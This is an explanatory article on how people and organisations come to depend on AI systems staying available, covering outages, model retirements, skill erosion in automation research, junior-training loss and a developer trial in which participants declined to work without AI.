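# Dependence on AI Continuity: What Happens When People and Organisations Cannot Do Without a System

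## What it means to depend on an AI system's continuity

In early March 2026, Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, had outages on a Monday and a Tuesday. Business Insider reported that a software engineer at Meta switched to tasks other than coding because he thought writing the code by hand might be slower. According to Briefly's digest of that report, *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, dozens of Claude users remarked on sites such as Reddit and Discord that they had become very reliant on it.

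A person or organisation depends on an AI system's continuity if they cannot meet their obligations acceptably when that system stops or changes. The engineer at Meta was at most a mild case, since he had other work to do. Dependence is different from heavy use. Someone who talks to an assistant all day may manage well enough without it, while an accountant who uses it once a quarter may be stuck if it is unavailable on the day a filing is due. During the March outages many users moved to ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, as the technology site tbreak (2026) reported, and some in the Middle East who already used several platforms found the disruption smaller.

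Many people could in principle be affected if an AI system became unavailable. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Use at work is more limited. Kemp, in the Gallup report *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported a separate national estimate that generative AI took up only 6.3% of total work hours in May.

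Many people use AI, but most use it only a little. This suggests that strong dependence is limited to certain areas for now, although a tool used for two or three hours a week can still be essential to a step that all the other work depends on. Programming seems to be one of the areas where dependence is strongest. Most of the outage stories in the press come from programmers, though only 16% of the AI users in Kemp's report use it for coding.

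### Trusting the answers and needing the system

A person can depend on an AI system by accepting its output or by counting on it to be available. Research on automation has two older terms for problems with accepting output. Complacency is checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works, as when a writer lets a misspelling through because the spell-checker did not flag it. Automation bias is favouring an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct, as when a writer changes a correctly spelled word because the spell-checker underlined it.

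Over-reliance is the broader term. It means relying on a system more than is justified by its reliability or by one's ability to cope without it. Dependence on continuity concerns the ability to cope. A bank could over-rely on a model that never makes a mistake if the bank has no way to serve its customers when the model is unavailable.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on financial regulation, builds on much the same distinction. Trustworthiness rules, such as the EU's AI Act, concern whether a system is accurate, fair, documented and overseen well enough to rely on. Operational-resilience rules, already in force for financial firms in Britain and the EU, assume that systems will fail. The British rules require a firm to decide in advance how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and to stay within that limit. Shelby argues that a firm can meet every trustworthiness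 requirement and still have a service that depends on one model from one outside provider, with no rehearsed way to carry on without it. Conversely, losing a mediocre system whose output everyone double-checks may cause little disruption.

The two kinds of reliance may still reinforce each other. When people stop checking the work, they also stop practising it, and may then find it harder to do unaided. Those who can't do the work unaided, in turn, have little reason to look for errors, because they would somehow have to correct each one themselves.

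### Five kinds of interruption

An interruption is any loss of the system, whatever the cause. Interruptions differ in how much warning people get, how long they last and who decided on them.

| Kind | What happens | Notice | Length | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The system fails | None | Usually minutes or hours | Nobody |
| Retirement | The provider withdraws the system | Often weeks or months | Permanent | The provider |
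| Forced replacement | The provider puts another model or version in its place | Varies, sometimes none | Usually permanent | The provider |
| Ordered removal | A government, court, regulator or employer tells people to stop using it | From none to a phase-out period | Until the order changes | An authority over the users or the provider |
| Deliberate pause | Someone in charge of the system switches it off, meaning to restart it | As much as the decider allows | Planned, or until some condition holds | The provider or the organisation using it |

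Most users can wait out a short outage, such as the one at Anthropic in September 2025, which lasted about half an hour according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage*. A retirement with six months' notice is permanent but leaves time to test a successor and retrain staff. An interruption is harder to plan for when it comes without warning and has no known end. An order with immediate effect can cause this, and so can an outage that is still going on.

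Forced replacement is unusual because users may not notice it. The name on the screen and the web address stay the same while the behaviour changes. Shelby calls one result silent degradation. After a provider changes the underlying model, answers can become less correct while still arriving on time and in the right format, so monitoring built to detect downtime will not detect the problem. The two kinds of reliance are connected here, because only users who still check the answers will find out that they have lost the system they depended on.

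A provider may deliberately pause a model in an emergency, when it suspects the model is unsafe. An organisation may also switch off an AI system for a day as a rehearsal, to see whether it can manage without the system. A diary study that asks workers to go without AI imposes a small pause too.

### What people can turn to instead

The harm from an interruption depends largely on the fallback, meaning another way of doing the work when the system is unavailable, such as by hand, with simpler software, or with another provider. Shelby sorts dependencies into three classes by substitutability, which is how easily the work could continue if the system were lost. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could run in a reduced form, such as on a manual process or a fixed set of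 rules, without breaching the firm's limit on disruption. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback and the service stops when the AI does.

A system can move between classes without any change to the software. Shelby's example is a firm that replaces a rule-based engine for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. While the old engine is still maintained, the firm can go back to it. Once the engine is decommissioned, the dependency is irreducible unless the firm has an equivalent alternative. If the contingency plan still lists the old process, the firm has what Shelby calls a fictional fallback, which exists on paper but lacks staff, current competence or recent rehearsal.

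Changing to another provider involves a switching cost, which is the money, time and know-how lost in the move. A second provider is also less useful as a backup if both can go down together. Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent systems for one shared reason. The half-hour outage of September 2025 took out Anthropic's chat service, its coding tool and the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models, all at once, so developers could not use one of them as a backup for another. Services from separate companies can also fail on the same morning. According to Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did so on 3 September 2026, though the timing alone does not establish a shared cause.

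### Lost assistance and skill erosion

When people lose a system and their work suffers, they may have lost only the benefit it gave them, or they may now perform worse than if they had never used it. Telling these apart requires comparing their performance with the system, their performance after losing it, and the performance of similar people who never had it.

Suppose that claims handlers at an invented insurer process 90 claims a day with an AI assistant. The assistant disappears and they process 60. Comparable handlers who never used an assistant process 70. Lost assistance is the gap between performance with the system and the performance of comparable people who never used it, here 90 − 70 = 20 claims. Skill erosion is the further gap that opens if people who lose the system perform worse than comparable people who never used it, here 70 − 60 = 10. If W stands for performance with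 the system, L for performance after losing it and N for the level of those who never had it, the whole drop splits like this:

W − L = (W − N) + (N − L), or 30 = 20 + 10.

Lost assistance occurs whenever a useful tool becomes unavailable. The insurer returns to where it would have been had it never bought the assistant, having processed extra claims in the meantime. Erosion leaves the handlers worse off than if they had never used the assistant. But erosion can also be zero, or even negative if working with the assistant taught the handlers something. They might then manage 75 claims without it, more than people who never had one.

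Comparing the handlers before and after the loss shows only the drop of 30. That drop is compatible with no erosion (if N is 60) and with erosion of 20 (if N is 80), and measuring W and L more precisely will not settle which is right. The insurer cannot rely on its staff's output before the assistant arrived either. If they handled 65 claims a day two years ago, but colleagues without an assistant now handle 70 after two more years of practice, the old figure would put erosion at 5 instead of 10. If claims had become more complicated over those two years, the old figure could instead overstate erosion. The insurer needs a comparison group from the same period, preferably one assigned at random, because people who choose to avoid AI may differ in skill from those who adopt it.

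The result also depends on when output is measured. Sixty claims on the first morning may reflect mislaid templates and general confusion, and the same handlers may be back at 70 a month later. A gap that closes in weeks reflects a period of adjustment more than a loss of ability, though a hospital or an air traffic control room may be unable to wait that long.

### How dependence builds up

Few organisations decide to become dependent on an AI system; they become dependent partly through habit. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by February 2026 software engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code themselves. The Meta engineer of the March outages did not think he had necessarily lost the ability, but he said the model had become a "single button action" even for the simplest things. The shift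 is gentler outside programming. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing since they took up AI, while most reported no change in mental effort. These self-reports are a poor guide to whether people could still search and write as well as before.

Setting staffing and deadlines to the assisted pace probably does more harm than habit, and does so even where nobody's skill has declined. Suppose the insurer receives 700 claims a day. Ten unaided handlers can clear them at 70 each. With the assistant, each handler clears 90, so eight are enough and the insurer lets two go. When the assistant fails, the remaining eight clear 480 and fall 220 short. Had their skills not eroded, they would clear 560 and still fall 140 short, so most of the shortfall comes from the smaller team. Shelby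 sees the same danger in a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre, an arrangement that is sound until the firm gives in to the temptation to shrink the centre below what the fallback needs.

Deadlines, like staffing, can come to depend on an AI system. *A quote from voxium* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post by an anonymous engineer who was new at a large company. The engineer described a team that made its specifications, code, tests and reports with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and managers who asked why the team was still slow. This is a single, unverified and bitter account, but it is easy to believe that once managers set schedules around the tool, they will treat the pace of unaided work as failure.

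People who use a system regularly build up saved prompts, connected documents, scripts and a sense of which requests it handles badly. Much of this is of little use with any other system, so switching gets harder with every month of use. This dependence can also grow without an employer's knowledge, which leaves the employer unable to plan a fallback. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* quotes a commentator on a ten-hour ChatGPT outage who thought the panic came less from engineering departments than from people who had "quietly integrated AI into dozens of daily tasks" without telling the IT department.

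Social expectations can make it awkward to limit one's use of AI. Amazon's cloud computing arm has been rolling out AI coding assistants to its staff, according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. Where colleagues and managers take such a tool for granted, an engineer who writes code unaided on Fridays to stay in practice may look slow. Across the US, 47% of employees told Gallup in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier.

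### Four views of dependence

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether dependence is a problem, and why. Some hold that it erodes people's skills, and that they discover the loss when the system fails and they have to do the work themselves. Others regard it as a reasonable adaptation, like dependence on mains electricity, and would put effort into keeping the systems reliable instead of preserving old skills. A third group argues that providers owe users continuity, because inviting people to build their work or lives around a system creates duties to them when the provider wants to withdraw it. And some worry most that dependence makes AI systems harder to stop, even when there is good reason to, because the more people need a system, the more disruption switching it off causes.

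## The view that automation erodes the ability to work without it

The worry that people lose abilities they hand over to machines is much older than AI assistants. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where someone may have to take over within minutes or seconds when the equipment fails. People can lose the skill, which fades over months or years without practice. Even fully skilled people can also lose track of the current situation within half an hour. Both lead to a poor takeover, but a person who has only lost track of events can catch up without having to relearn the skill.

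### Bainbridge's argument

The most influential statement of the case is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that engineers who see human operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to replace them with automation. But the engineers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, and the operators get whatever remains. Usually they have to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

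Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough just watching may control the process like an inexperienced one. He also finds it harder to tell what is wrong, because the swings could come from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged corrections. Since he takes over when something unusual is happening, he needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

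Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the plant, and that knowledge also fades. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often; Bainbridge's example of unused knowledge is a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Knowledge of the plant also develops only through trying things and seeing whether they work, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

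Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's present state, what it is likely to do next, and what they were about to do. Learning this takes time. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic controller must act on very little information.

Bainbridge considered it impossible for a person to monitor an automatic system well. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a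 fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the problem is beyond control. If a firm installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the human who checks its decisions has no good way of telling which ones to accept.

Bainbridge mostly recommended practice. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Frequent alarms would at least give operators experience. The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, so she concluded that they may require the greatest investment in training.

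Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and in her remark about later generations she was passing on a worry, not reporting a finding. The argument also assumes that somebody has to take over when the automation fails. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended that the plant shut itself down automatically, which makes rusty skills matter much less. Unlike an aircraft in flight, much office work can stop and wait for repairs, at least for an afternoon.

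### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories, including use and misuse. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence that choice, and individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict. Misuse means relying on automation too much, which leads people to miss its failures or make biased decisions. Complacency and automation bias both count as misuse.

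Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms. Designers cause this when they forget how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a fault, 100,000 cases will include 100 faults and produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. About nine alarms in ten are false, so operators soon start ignoring them.

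Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without regard for the consequences for the people who work with it, whose jobs become whatever the automation leaves over. Abuse matters most for dependence on continuity. The insurer that let two of its ten claims handlers go abused automation in this way, and it became unable to cope without its assistant even if every remaining handler checked the assistant's work carefully.

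Trust is a poor guide to dependence. In the 2021 slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens points out that the correlation between the two is often low. People will use a system they distrust if they are overloaded or their company requires it.

### Why people stop watching

By then Parasuraman had tested complacency in the laboratory. In an early version of the experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did a simulated flying task on a computer. They manually kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks, while software monitored four gauges and corrected most of the faults. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

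Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 faults caught in every block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. At first, the two groups caught about the same share of the faults that the software missed. From the second block onwards, those with varying reliability caught significantly more of these faults, and after the fourth block they caught over 80% of them. The share caught by those with constant reliability stayed low.

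In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people. When people had three tasks, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at catching faults the software missed if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught these faults very efficiently in both cases. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to come from having other things to do. Someone dividing limited attention among three tasks loses little by neglecting the automated one until the automation fails.

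In a 1992 experiment, people whose software missed seven of every sixteen faults watched it no better than people whose software missed two. Within that range, it mattered only whether the reliability changed, so the experiments don't quite show that people watch more reliable systems less. The researchers' explanation was that people form an opinion of a device early and stop revising it unless its behaviour keeps surprising them. If they are right, a system that almost never fails should be among the least watched, because nothing disturbs that opinion. This extrapolation is plausible, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance supports it, but nobody in the 1992 experiment had software that was more than 87.5% reliable. Wickens describes the extreme case as an automation failure so rare that a typical user never experiences one.

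For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the software off. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group, although both had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand during practice. The constant-reliability group had used the software for only 100 minutes, so its members had probably picked up a habit of looking elsewhere rather than forgotten how to do the task. Another experiment in the same report switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control. This mildly supports Bainbridge's idea of regular hands-on periods, though ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

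In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Wickens suggests more specific training, in which people experience a failure before they use the system for real.

### Out of the loop

People who have handed a process to automation are often slow or clumsy when they have to take it back, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations in a specialist field, and then making the program fail. People with lower situation awareness (a poorer grasp of what was going on around them) took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on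 how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Wickens uses this division to explain what goes wrong when people have to take over from automation. People who no longer watch the process don't notice that the automation has failed. Others notice, but don't understand what the automation was doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

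Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) used a meta-analysis to test whether the problem grows with the degree of automation. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two systems, and ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or took on a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, the automated versions would be an alert about abnormal symptoms, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and a pump that delivers the drug.

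For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance by hand after it broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. Wickens compares this to felling trees, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation chose what to do as well as analysing information.

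The results behind these averages vary a lot. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people did the main task by hand after a breakdown, and some of those found no effect. Tau measures how consistent a decline is, not how large. Since the experiments took place in laboratories, they mostly concern attention and awareness, and can't show what happens to someone's skills over a career.

Automation can still be worthwhile even if it makes people perform worse when the system fails. Let p be the probability that the system fails on a given occasion, B the benefit of more automation when it works, and C the extra harm when it doesn't. More automation is worthwhile on average as long as (1 − p)B > pC. If the system fails once in a thousand occasions, the extra harm has to be more than 999 times the routine benefit to outweigh it. The harm from a crash could easily be that large, unlike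 the harm from a late invoice. But this calculation treats C as fixed, and the skill-erosion view implies that C grows with every year that people rely on the system.

Some of the harm is avoidable. One option is to automate less fully, for example by having a system diagnose problems but leaving the decision to a person, though this gives up some of the benefit. Another is to show people how the system reached its result and the confidence level it assigned. Wickens counts 15 studies of such transparency, of which 12 found that it made failures less harmful and none found that it made them more harmful.

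### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied the gradual loss of skill. They had 16 working airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator while they took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying time, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next.

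All 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in flying on basic instruments and in navigating by radio beacon. Only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots what control movements to make) turned off, and none practised navigating by beacon alone.

| Kind of skill | What the pilots had to do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
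| Scanning instruments and handling the controls | Hold the assigned course on arrival, without autopilot or flight director | 1 of 48 assignments missed |
| Scanning instruments and handling the controls | Hold the assigned altitude on arrival, in the same way | 5 of 48 assignments missed |
| Navigation | Tune in to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots failed |
| Navigation | Find the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 pilots missed it |
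| Navigation | Stay above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 pilots went below it |
| Recognising failures | Hold altitude despite a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots strayed |
| Recognising failures | Cope with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots set off the stall warning |

The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. They were rusty but made few serious errors, and some of their trouble came from using only part of the automation. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director on and only 2 of 32 with it off.

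The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. Only one got through the arrival, approach and climb without a navigation error. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. The pilots lost track of where they were and what they had to do next, which the flight management computer normally tracks for them. They still knew how to work the radio equipment, and almost all of them tuned it correctly and reached the beacon. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning between four and 13 times. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines practise only a few familiar failures.

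This agrees with a study from 1971, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and then tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had survived, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Pilots in automated cockpits may keep these skills better, because they can follow along while the computer navigates. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspected that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight. The causation could also run the other way, or people who are easily distracted might be worse at navigating.

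The study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had always flown without automation, and no results from years earlier for these 16 pilots on the same tests, so it can't show whether their skills had eroded or the tasks had always been difficult. The copilot was also told not to point out problems, whereas a real copilot would have done so. Even so, difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the contrast between the two kinds of skill, especially as Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same contrast in pilots they had first trained to proficiency.

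### When firms stop training juniors

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) extends the argument from people who lose a skill they once had to whole organisations, where a skill can disappear even though no individual has forgotten anything.

Rohde describes a five-step process. AI produces plausible work, and managers infer that it has replaced the ability behind the work. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside providers. Less visible problems then build up, as someone has to verify the output, experienced staff leave with undocumented knowledge, and fewer juniors learn the job. If enough firms do this, the whole economy becomes more fragile. None of this requires bad faith. A firm sees the savings from a hiring freeze that quarter, but it cannot easily trace a shortage of experienced staff five years later to any one decision.

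The effect on juniors is the most important part of this argument. In many professions, people gradually learn the judgement that senior work requires by doing simple tasks and having their work corrected. These tasks are among the easiest to give to AI. Suppose a software firm has 40 senior engineers, loses four a year, and replaces them by promoting four juniors who have each had five years of training. If it stops hiring juniors, nothing seems to change for five years, because the juniors already in training are promoted on schedule and the firm saves on salaries. In the sixth year the number of seniors drops to 36, and by the tenth it is 20. Even if the firm resumes hiring as soon as it notices the first drop, the new juniors will not be ready until the eleventh year.

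The remaining seniors would also find it harder to explain why their systems behave as they do. Much of that knowledge was never written down, such as why a strange-looking piece of code exists, which old customer still relies on it, and what broke the last time someone removed it. Rohde compares this with US government agencies that still run critical systems in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, and are short of people who can maintain them. An organisation in this position can keep producing work but struggles to recover when something unusual breaks.

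Rohde's paper combines existing research and presents no new data, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. He cites research in which demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI, but acknowledges that it does not single out junior programmers. Some of his evidence of AI's weaknesses is also out of date. He relies on a 2025 trial in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools on their own large projects, and the tools have improved greatly since. He accepts that AI can raise both output and quality where human review remains strong, and objects only to using those gains as a reason to employ and train fewer people.

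Better AI weakens Rohde's claim that firms are mistaken about what AI can do. But it also makes the loss of juniors more likely, since a firm whose AI does simple tasks well has less reason to hire beginners for them. If AI eventually does the senior work too, the lack of senior engineers may matter mainly when the AI is unavailable. Long interruptions would be the worst, because a firm can't train senior engineers quickly.

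### How much of this applies to AI assistants

None of these experiments involved anything like a general assistant. An autopilot does a fixed set of tasks for people who trained for years and must stay in practice to keep their licences, whereas an assistant does part of almost any task on request, and most of its users have had no training with it. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, argues that the arrangement Bainbridge described is nevertheless returning in offices, where AI agents do the work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. Several parts of the older research seem to apply, but not all.

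Time pressure is the biggest difference between cockpits and offices. Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not in a hurry. A pilot may have seconds to understand what the autopilot was doing, while an analyst who loses an assistant can spend an hour rereading the documents. The out-of-the-loop problem should therefore be milder in most offices. It could still be serious for someone on call when a payment system fails, particularly if an AI agent wrote the system and nobody has read the code. According to the same essay, such stressful decisions probably come up more often than people think.

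The complacency experiments also tested something different from an outage. Participants had to notice that software was missing faults while it still appeared to work, whereas noticing that an assistant will not load takes no vigilance. The experiments are more relevant to the silent degradation that can follow a forced replacement, when, as Tan and colleagues point out, people have to infer the change from scattered errors while they carry on with their work. The findings probably apply well to such cases, since office workers nearly always have other things to do while an assistant is running.

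The pilots are a discouraging precedent for retaining skills. They kept their physical flying skills but had trouble with cognitive ones, such as keeping track of a plan and spotting what doesn't fit, and assistants take over cognitive work almost exclusively. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, thinks that Bainbridge's warnings still hold for AI and that AI's focus on cognitive tasks creates new difficulties. Pilots also have recency rules and simulators, while few accountants or programmers have to prove every six months that they can still work unaided. But cognitive work is broad, and a lawyer who has an assistant draft routine letters may get more practice at difficult judgements than before, a benefit that autopilots don't offer in the same way.

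Casner and colleagues warned that their more reassuring result depends on pilots mastering the skill in the first place, and that changes in training could invalidate it. Many people now start a job with an AI assistant already in place. They may end up worse at unaided work than comparable beginners who had to manage alone, because they never learned the skill rather than because they forgot it. In an outage, the employer has the same problem either way. Bainbridge's worry about later generations and Rohde's about juniors both apply to these workers, and evidence from experienced pilots is least useful for them.

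Unlike most autopilots, an assistant can also teach by explaining a step, answering a follow-up question or setting an exercise. Bainbridge doubted that presenting information well is enough for someone to learn it. People remember information better when they have to work out what it means, so an operator may learn little from a display that makes everything obvious. Someone who asks an assistant for an explanation and then solves the next problem alone is practising, but someone who only reads the explanation may not be. A record of how often people use AI would show little difference between these habits.

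The human-factors research gives good reason to expect some erosion of skill among users of AI assistants, but no estimate of its size. More direct evidence comes from recent withdrawal experiments and from studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies and an accounting firm that dropped its software.

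## The view that dependence is a reasonable adaptation

Losing a skill is a problem only if the skill is still worth having. People have often given up skills that a tool made unnecessary. Few accountants today could add a long column of figures by hand as fast as their predecessors did, and few would gain much by learning to. On this view, someone who can no longer write a script or draft a report without an AI assistant is usually in the same position, and has done nothing wrong.

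Staying in practice also takes time. Suppose an analyst works without AI on one day in ten, and gets half as much done on those days. In a year of 220 working days, she loses 11 days' work. If her assistant is down for two days that year, being in practice can save her at most two days' work during the outages. She would do better to put up with them and spend the 11 days on something the assistant does badly, such as interviewing clients. The calculation could come out differently if an interruption lasted for months or put lives at risk. It also leaves out any mistakes by the assistant that she catches only because she is in practice.

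Refusing a good tool has drawbacks too, which is why Parasuraman and Riley counted disuse as a problem alongside misuse. These drawbacks are easy to overlook. If a doctor insists on typing every letter herself and her patients wait an extra week for their referrals, nobody records the delay as a failure of technology.

### Electricity, search engines and spreadsheets

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users to give up language models for four working days. Some participants likened it to being without a dishwasher, a car, Google or Microsoft Word. The researchers interpreted the gaps this left in participants' work as signs that they had adapted to a technology, and argued against treating the gaps as personal shortcomings or lost skill.

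Electricity is the most favourable comparison for this view. Hardly anyone who depends on it could generate it, but this rarely matters because specialists keep the grid running. Hospitals can't wait for repairs, so they have their own generators. The example supports depending on a system that other people know how to maintain, with a backup wherever a stoppage would be dangerous, but it gives less support to depending on a system with no backup.

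Electricity is also easier to replace than an AI model. The current is the same whoever sells it, so a household can change supplier without buying a new kettle. A spreadsheet program on a firm's own computers can keep working after its maker discontinues it, and rival programs can open most of its files. Most AI assistants run on the provider's computers and stop when the provider withdraws them. Another company's model may respond differently to the same prompt. A model that a firm has downloaded and runs itself can, like the spreadsheet program, keep working after its maker discontinues it.

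Older tools also leave more of the judgement to the user than AI assistants do. Someone who totals a column in a spreadsheet still decides which figures belong there and can usually see whether the total is plausible. A traditional search engine finds pages for the user to read. An AI assistant can choose the figures, read the pages and write the conclusion. Its users may therefore lose the skills they need to notice a mistake, which rarely happened to people who stopped doing long division by hand.

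### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Some of the clearest evidence of how much people now prefer to work with AI comes from an experiment that this preference disrupted. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the 2025 trial that Rohde relied on, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. It began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

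The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, with a median of ten years' experience. They contributed more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, spread over 143 repositories (stores of code). Developers submitted a description of each task before starting it. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for that task, and the developer recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average times should reflect the effect of AI on the submitted tasks.

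The difficulty was in which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

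METR thinks developers declined to join its trial mainly because they now expect AI to speed them up more. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. The trial doesn't show how many of those who declined would have accepted at the old rate.

A few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI halves the time. If the developer submits only the first eight, the researchers will compare 40 hours with 36 and find a saving of 10%.

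METR's estimates were uncertain even before allowing for this. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect. METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the speedup, because the missing developers and tasks are probably those that benefit most from AI, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the speedup's size.

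The measurements had other problems. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

### Unwilling or unable

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) overstated this by describing it as an outright refusal that prevented METR from repeating its study. Most of the developers who took part finished at least some tasks without AI, and METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

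Not wanting to work without AI is different from being unable to. More money may persuade someone who dislikes doing a task by hand, but someone who has lost the ability will struggle whatever the pay. METR suggests higher pay as one way to get more developers to comply, which would make little sense if they couldn't do the work. One participant compared programming without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which people can usually still do even if they complain about it.

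The developer who finished none of the tasks without AI is the closest the trial comes to a case of inability, but even this developer may have preferred to spend the time on other things. Most participants were experienced enough to have learned programming before AI assistants became common, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have never worked without them. Unwillingness can also become inability if people avoid unaided work for long enough.

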